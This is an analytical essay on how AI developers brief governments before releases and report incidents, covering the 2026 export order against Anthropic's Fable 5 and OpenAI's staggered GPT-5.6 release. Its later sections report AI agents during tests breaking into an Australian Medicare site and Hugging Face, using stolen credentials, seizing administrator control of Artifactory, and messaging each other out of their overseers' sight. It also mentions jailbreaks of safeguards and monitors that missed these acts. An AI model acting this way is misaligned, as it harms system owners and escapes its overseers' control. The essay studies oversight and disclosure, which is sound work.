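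A government may also use what it learns to attack others. All four non-American agencies that signed the June warning belong to signals intelligence organisations, which have reasons to keep secret a flaw they could exploit. The NSA has the same reasons, so this is also an argument against telling some agencies at home. ENISA has no hacking unit, but it works with 27 governments, some of which have one. Fear of offensive use can hardly explain why OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes so early.

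Delay is a much stronger objection to giving agencies test access than to briefing them. ENISA took more than three months to get access after it was invited, and a developer that waited for every interested country to get access would rarely release anything. An engineer could brief 30 agencies for an hour each in less than a week.

These objections depend on what the developer sends, so it does not have to tell every agency the same thing. In the hospital case, the company could stagger its notice:

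| Date | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May | CISA and the program's maker | The full notification |
| 12 May | Agencies in other countries whose hospitals use the program | The model's general abilities, the release date and a request to have hospital technicians available in late May |
| 25 May, if the patch is ready | The same agencies | The program's name and the patch |
| 1 June | The public | The release announcement |

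A leak on 12 May would reveal that a capable model was coming, which would embarrass the company but give attackers little useful information. The BSI would get the name of the vulnerable program a week before the release, so that German hospitals could install the patch before the model was widely available. If the patch were late, the company would have to choose between naming a program that nobody could yet repair and leaving foreign hospitals without a specific warning. The BSI could request the name but could not require the company to disclose it.

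## How governments influence releases without a formal veto

Agencies in the developer's own country often can only make requests too, but a company has more reason to listen to them because the same government may be a customer and another department may control the company's exports.

In the hospital case, suppose CISA wants the company to move the release from 1 June to 1 July so that hospitals have time to install the patch. CISA would probably start with advice, explaining that the software's maker needs until 10 June. The company may then decide to wait, because no developer wants its model to become known for shutting down hospitals. If advice fails, a more senior official can phone the chief executive to ask for the delay. The chief executive then has to consider the consequences of refusing, even though the call adds no new facts about the model.

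A company that ignores an agency's concerns may lose government business. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could hint that it won't renew a contract. CISA can also raise its concerns with a department that has more power over the company. The Commerce Department has no general authority to forbid a release, but it can require an export licence, and a company with customers and staff worldwide may be unable to sell a product that foreigners aren't allowed to use.

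Notification makes each of these easier, because officials have to know about a release before they can object to it. They may still object too late, as happened with Anthropic in June 2026.

### Pressure through contracts

Months before the June dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The administration also made Anthropic the first US business to be labelled a supply chain risk, a label that barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work.

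The dispute was over the military's use of Anthropic's models rather than their release, but it shows the limits of contract pressure. Anthropic sued instead of accepting the terms, and a federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May, with two lawsuits still open, the company nevertheless had a renegotiated testing agreement with CAISI. A developer with many private customers can survive losing the government as a customer, but it is much more exposed to an order that affects all its customers at once.

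### What officials knew before the Fable 5 launch

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government Fable 5's launch date several times and that the government did not object. In the weeks before the launch, US government testers, UK AISI and private organisations helped Anthropic's teams look for weaknesses in the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Several sources told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'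 triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the government had called this launch the first test case for Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week earlier.

Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that UK AISI, in a brief test, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Anyone who read the post knew on 9 June that somebody would probably get past some of the safeguards eventually.

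However, officials had other reasons to distrust the company. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos, and the administration had approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might be linked to China. A source close to the company said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to.

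The dispute seems to have come partly from a misunderstanding about what kind of notification the list was. If officials thought they were approving the partners, 50 additions would look like a breach, even if Anthropic thought it had only promised to keep them informed and had done so. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggests on that basis that the directive may have been ready in advance.

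### 11 and 12 June

The crisis began with researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

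| 12 June, Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and fail to persuade it to withdraw the model, according to one official |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 pm | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives |
| Evening | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phones Lutnick about the letter |
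| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei told Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

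The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that in the first call the government asked the company to remove the model but gave no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. But in both accounts, the government first asked Anthropic to act and used its legal power a few hours later, when the company had not done so.

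They also disagree about how serious the problem was. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do everything in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw the report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 100 other security researchers also objected to the restrictions.

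In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said CAISI carried out such assessments. CAISI would have had to work fast, because Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the government demanded the models' removal at 1 pm on Friday. The NSA's earlier push for controls might explain the speed. Officials could already have done much of the evaluation before Amazon called, in which case the call would have affected the timing more than the outcome.

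Anthropic had told officials in its notifications when the model would launch and what it could do, but this did not protect the company afterwards. The government had neither objected before 9 June nor promised anything, and a new finding from a third party led it to change its position within three days.

### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that a named export now needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national.

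Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

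Both grounds assume that a foreigner who uses Fable 5 receives an export. This is doubtful, because a user in Canada receives the model's answers but not the model itself, whose weights stay on a server. The department's export office had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. It had not withdrawn those opinions, and companies rely on them. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the office authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think the office already had it.

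The rules also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The letter could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff and foreign users in America only through this concept. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

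The government could reply that a model's answers do give away some of the technology, because a competitor can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

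The letter's scope is also a problem, because it applied worldwide, to Danes and Japanese as well as Russians, while the regulation on military intelligence covers only a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

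Four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, mainly about procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked when the government had first told Anthropic of its concerns, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

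Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. He was describing how his department normally sends such letters, and didn't really answer the members' question about the separate process for emerging technologies.

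A government may be able to get a model taken offline quickly even if its legal argument is too weak to win in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it annulled. But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. A company can hardly leave a model online for months while a court decides whether the order was lawful.

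### How the controls came off

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Over the weekend Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without a result. Two days later Politico reported that the parties were working on a deal, which would include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

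On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Reddie (2026), he had decided that safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and he also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The government continued to restrict Fable 5, which stayed offline for several more days even though it was the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who would use the model, since it had a list of Mythos 5 users and could not have one for a public product.

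Meanwhile, engineers worked on the safeguards. According to the US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough, and the company made more. The agency heads then gave their approval one after another. Axios reported that by 27 June several agencies had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return.

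CAISI can't give orders to anyone. In an ordinary evaluation, Anthropic could have launched whatever CAISI concluded. During these 18 days, however, the company could not relaunch until Commerce lifted the licence requirement, and Commerce was listening to CAISI and the NSA. This gave the two agencies something close to a veto, although neither has one in law.

It is less clear how much safer the changes made the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its new safeguard stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's testers did not consider the original safeguards weak.

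Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). His letter, which Reuters saw, refers to three undertakings by the company, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them
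- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government.

The undertaking about future models extends furthest, because it gives officials a part in launches that Anthropic has not yet planned. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter to Brown also reserves the right to reinstate the licence requirement if the company does not meet its obligations or circumstances change.

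Anthropic published a longer list of promises. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff available during testing. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its reports on malicious users before publication, and provide computing power for government testing. Providing computing power addresses one of CAISI's practical problems, but it also makes CAISI more dependent on the company it tests.

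These commitments are much more specific than anything in Anthropic's safety policy. They are voluntary, but the company agreed to them while its best product was off the market, and the Commerce Department has told it what may happen if it breaks them.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer, or the release to start with only about 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

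On Friday 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model to those customers. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that it was doing so at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. OpenAI told reporters that it sends names and the government gives feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Fortune and Axios both described the customers as approved by the government. Neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what happened if officials objected to a name, so it is unclear whether officials only gave feedback or could reject a customer.

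Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to give everybody access that day. The company said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept good tools from defenders and others.

CAISI ran more tests over the next week and a half, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 3 July, two days after Fable 5 returned, Axios reported that OpenAI was in daily technical discussions with officials and did not know what Anthropic had agreed with them. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would be generally available on 9 July, and it launched that day, 13 days after the preview began.

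OpenAI may not have objected to all of this. It wrote that tests cannot capture all the ways people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But Altman's message shows that OpenAI had been ready to manage that uncertainty without excluding nearly all of its customers.

The request was much easier for the government to use than the letter. It delayed a general release by about two weeks, nearly as long as Fable 5 was offline, and the government didn't have to find a legal basis for it. It also left customers nothing to challenge in court, because the decision was formally OpenAI's.

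### The argument that this is licensing

The day after the June letter, one person told Axios that "this is a de-facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress published the most developed version of this argument after the August framework. It says that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The argument rests on four premises, some better supported than others.

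The government showed on 12 June that it can take a model off the market, although a court might yet decide that it did so unlawfully. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar. It objects to the government having this power without public rules or review.

The argument also requires evidence that the government would use this power against companies that turn down a request. Sacks's account supports this, because he presents the order as the result of a refusal. Testimony from Kessler, a senior official, supports it too. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they don't follow the path in the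 June order.

The third premise is that companies comply because of this threat. The Center is surely right that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI had also been cooperating with officials since before 12 June and had its own reasons for caution. It told Axios it thought the administration still had the interests of American AI at heart. An outsider cannot tell how much each factor contributed, but the threat probably explains why OpenAI accepted tighter restrictions than it had expected.

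Finally, the government has to be making the decisions that a licensing authority would make. The Center names three of these: what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public gets it. In the GPT-5.6 case, officials approved the early customers, and the public did not get the model on 26 June because of the officials' request. There is less evidence about standards. CAISI and the NSA applied some standard when they rejected Anthropic's first changes, but they have not said what it was.

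The White House disputes this account of its influence over releases. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause in order 14409 against mandatory licensing.

This is legally correct for GPT-5.6. No licence requirement applied to the model, and OpenAI could have released it to everybody on 26 June without breaking any known rule. It would not have been correct for Fable 5 two weeks earlier, when Lutnick's letter expressly required a licence. It is also hard to reconcile with an administration official's statement to Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. A company that heard both the White House statement and Kessler's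 testimony would be unwise to plan its next launch based only on the statement.

A developer could test the White House's claim that companies are free to refuse by turning down a request and seeing whether anything happened. No developer is known to have tried this with a major model since 12 June. Until one does, the government and its critics can continue to disagree about whether companies comply freely or out of fear.

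The word "licensing" is misleading in one respect, because the arrangement in June had the delays of a licensing system without much of its security. Under a real licensing system, a company knows what to apply for, can appeal against a refusal, and can sell a licensed product until somebody formally takes the licence away. Anthropic had informed the government, let it test the safeguards and heard no objection, but it still lost the product after three days.

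Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. The Center worries about favouritism, such as a president letting a company in which his family has invested release a model while a competitor waits. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret standards would make it hard to detect.

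The Center's description seems fair for the four weeks from 12 June to 9 July, when two of the leading American developers could not sell their best models to the public until officials were satisfied. It is harder to defend as a description of a permanent system. OpenAI presented the restrictions as a stopgap until the framework was ready, and the government might not have continued a practice it had used twice in a month.

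### Anthropic's case for a statutory process

In its statement on the night of the June order, Anthropic repeated its earlier view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that description. It also warned that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, no developer could launch anything, because every model has such weaknesses.

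On 30 June the company added that the rules should be written into strong regulation and apply equally to all frontier developers. It was the only company to receive such a letter, so it has an obvious interest in equal treatment, though it would have been easier for it to call for no blocking power at all.

If Anthropic's principles had applied in June, they would have changed the government's procedure more than its power. The government would have had to tell the company what the problem was before setting a deadline, and to show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than models already on sale. It might still have issued the same order. The letter to Anthropic contained no details of the national security concern, so the company could not prepare a proper reply.

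Just Security argues that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders. Because officials had no formal veto, they stopped a release with a tool designed for shipments of chips. Mayer Brown describes a more modest improvement that needs no new law. The department would publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would at least know which models cause concern.

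### How later launches went

Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that at the end of July, with the framework nearly finished, it was still unclear whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The launches that followed were calmer, and much less is known about the government's role in them.

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before releasing it in September. Altman called the process productive, according to CBS News, a clear change of tone from "bad news". The review may have become quicker and more predictable, or OpenAI may have learned to plan for it by starting earlier and not promising customers a date. In either case, the company treated the review as a normal part of a launch.

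Officials also continued to make requests about more than the release date. The White House briefly asked that American testers see new models before British ones, which required no more legal authority than its request about GPT-5.6.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, but it is unclear whether the government had asked it to. The restriction alone is not evidence of pressure, since Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, well before any export order. Officials can also influence a model that is released without restrictions. Anthropic has since put *Claude Fable 5.2*, a successor to the recalled model, on general sale to subscribers directly and to businesses through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under its June commitments, Anthropic probably gave the government early access to that model, and officials may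 have asked for changes that nobody outside noticed.

In its public documents, the administration has meanwhile moved towards self-regulation. In the autumn, the White House and leading developers issued a voluntary document. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step but says that questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. One is what Commerce would do if a developer ignored a request. The department withdrew its June letter to Anthropic without conceding that it had lacked the power to send it, and Kessler told Congress in July that his office still had the tools.

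## Telling governments after an incident

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching spending on medicines as part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. The Australian government learned of the break-in from an email that OpenAI sent almost 12 weeks later.

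### How an incident report differs from a warning

In the hospital case, the notification of 10 May warned about what a model could do. Suppose instead that the model had escaped onto the internet during a test in April and got into a real hospital's patient records. The company should then call the hospital before it calls CISA, because only the hospital can close the security hole and change its passwords. Until the hospital closes the hole, anyone else who finds it can use it too.

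The hospital also has to find out what the model did. If the hospital keeps server logs for 60 days and the company calls two days after the incident, technicians can check which records the model opened and whether an earlier intruder came in the same way. If the company calls after 83 days, the logs from the incident are gone, and the hospital has to rely on the company's account.

That account may be unusually good, because a company that runs an agent can keep a transcript of the agent's commands. Victims of ordinary hackers hardly ever get such a transcript. Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct an attack in July from more than 17,000 recorded events. It still did not know which model the attacker had used when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

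A developer also risks much more by reporting an incident. Some customers may be impressed to learn that a model is very good at hacking, but a report that it has hacked somebody could become evidence in a lawsuit or a criminal case. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

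A lawyer might therefore want to establish all the facts before the company tells anyone. But the victim would usually prefer an incomplete report on the first day, because it can start changing passwords before anyone knows exactly what happened.

### The dates in four cases

The table covers four cases from 2026 in which models under test or in training reached real systems. Australian dates are in local time (it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got into the Medicare site). A dash means that a date is unconfirmed, not that the incident went unreported.

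| Case | Event | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (Services Australia, itself the victim) | By 24 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | White House by 23 July; European Commission by about 1 August | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
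| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | European Commission by about 1 August | 30 July |
| Google | — | — | — | — | September |

Most of the Medicare dates come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline. Human Resources Director's *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026) shows that the breach was public by 24 September. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

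A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been told about the Hugging Face attack, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. It is unclear when he was told or whether OpenAI told him directly. The European Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed it on their incidents, SBS News reported shortly before new AI Act rules took effect on 2 August.

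Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google confirmed its own case in September.

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack five days before OpenAI, the developer, did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and got in touch again. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same attack separately. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the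 day it understood this and told the public the next day.

### Slow detection

The Medicare report took much longer. The email came 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. It took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials responsible for national cybersecurity.

Slow detection caused the longest delay. OpenAI had records of what the agent had done, but it found the break-in only when the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of earlier training and evaluation runs, which numbered in the billions. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to go through some 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide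 about incidents involving its agents.

Monitoring agents while they run detects incidents faster than searching old records. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now monitors agents during tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. It said this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, as reported in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. In its technical report, OpenAI estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

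An alert helps only if the person who receives it understands it. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the company's research network, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with software packages. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how the agents had been communicating, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this timeline as the most interesting part of the report.

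OpenAI did report one thing promptly in those weeks. On 6 July, a day after responders discovered the damage, it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. Software companies have reported flaws to one another for decades, so the security team knew whom to tell. It had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that agents were breaking out of their test environments.

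An earlier report might also have served as a warning. On 26 May, during unrelated training, OpenAI's agents had found six exposed Hugging Face access tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to create a repository on the site. Hugging Face would have known seven weeks before the July attack that an AI company's agents were using its customers' credentials, and could have looked for more of this activity. Revoking those six tokens would not have prevented the attack, because the agents used different ones in July.

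### An email to the wrong inbox

OpenAI also treated the Medicare break-in as a software flaw. At 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September, it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, takes security tips from the public. In five paragraphs, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had used it to run instructions on the server. It offered to brief the agency's security team and provide evidence.

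Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they started testing whether the flaw was real, and on Tuesday they confirmed it. Information Age reports that the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

The government caused some of this delay. A tip about a flaw in a statistics website would normally go to technicians first, and the message did not seem important enough to take to a prime minister. Even so, the agency's cybersecurity team could have told the national coordinator on the Friday that an American company's AI agent had been running commands on a government server.

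OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody had told it how to report such an event. In early September, Reuters revealed another case, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", and the company then acknowledged that the industry had no "clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI was working on its own reporting framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary framework would be enough.

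But the lack of a standard cannot explain why OpenAI chose such an obscure address when it already had contacts at the top of the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, nine days before the email. Guardian Australia reported that the breach did not come up, according to the Romanian outlet Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard about it by then. If he hadn't, the company's security staff had kept the breach of a foreign government's system to themselves for almost three weeks.

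### OpenAI's evidence in Sydney

On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and began with an apology. When members asked about the delay, he gave two explanations.

First, OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. This is plausible, since the company had a large backlog of possible incidents, but the extra weeks did not make its report accurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved in its later public statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Staff who trusted the email might have left those credentials in use. If OpenAI had called in mid-August and admitted it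 was not sure, Services Australia could have changed them as a precaution.

Kwon's second explanation was that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This fits the choice of inbox, the wording of the email and the quick report to JFrog in July. It explains the 29-day delay less well, because a security team with that view would still have good reason to report the vulnerability quickly, and OpenAI took one day to report the flaw in Artifactory.

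Legal caution may have contributed to the delay, but there is little direct evidence. Guardian Australia's source said that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to generate parts of the email and that people had checked the final version. This shows that lawyers were involved in the wording, but not that they delayed the email. In the response to the Hugging Face attack, outside counsel retained the technical experts, and OpenAI still informed the victim within hours.

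The two cases also differ in what the victims knew. Hugging Face had already discovered and announced the attack, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. An outsider could conclude that OpenAI reports quickly when it expects to be found out, but the July attack was also far more serious and had the whole company's attention. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it eventually reported a breach it could probably have kept secret.

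Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company promised to notify affected parties immediately, update them regularly and make sure several parts of a government were informed. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The 48-hour alert to New South Wales is the first evidence that the new practice works, though OpenAI sent it while a parliamentary inquiry was waiting to question one of its executives.

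Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases and found no breaches of Australian government websites. The committee could not check this because Anthropic holds the transcripts.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

Even a company that wants to report everything has to decide what to include. OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies besides Services Australia, and none of it was as clear:

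- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used credentials that a public mapping tool supplies to every visitor's browser, and received internal configuration details and logs.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get around access controls and failed. What they did download appears to have been public.

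The third case is the hardest. Nothing was stolen, but the agent that attacked the Medicare site had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the same institute. A timely report of that attempt would have been useful, because the attempt showed that an agent was willing to attack government websites to answer a question about statistics. But an agency that received a report about every blocked request would soon stop reading them. A developer could, for example, report successful break-ins immediately and send a monthly summary of failed attempts.

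### What governments did once they knew

Services Australia did not need any power over OpenAI to do the most useful work. Its staff confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, began to repair it and strengthened the system's defences. They could have done all of this in August. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. On that estimate, 29 days was a long time to leave the agency unaware of a flaw that could be exploited without a password.

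Agencies could also warn others. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The notice describes how the models had reached Hugging Face's systems and draws attention to the risks of increasingly capable agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of OpenAI's agents had broken into the Medicare site five weeks earlier, but apparently nobody at the directorate or OpenAI knew that yet. The directorate did not need a private report to write the notice, because it could learn about the attack from the two companies' public statements.

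In Washington, Kratsios was monitoring the situation, and President Trump told reporters on 30 July that the administration was "looking at controls". The agencies' voluntary guidance followed in October. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) had argued in July that developers still largely decided how to disclose incidents and what information reached officials. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. A Senate inquiry can put public pressure on a company that CAISI cannot, but this one began about seven weeks after OpenAI's own disclosure.

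The Australian government had a stronger reason to act because it was both the victim and the authority. It set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The tabled messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A hacked government has its own reasons to control the timing of an announcement, so public disclosure may be slow even after a fast private report.

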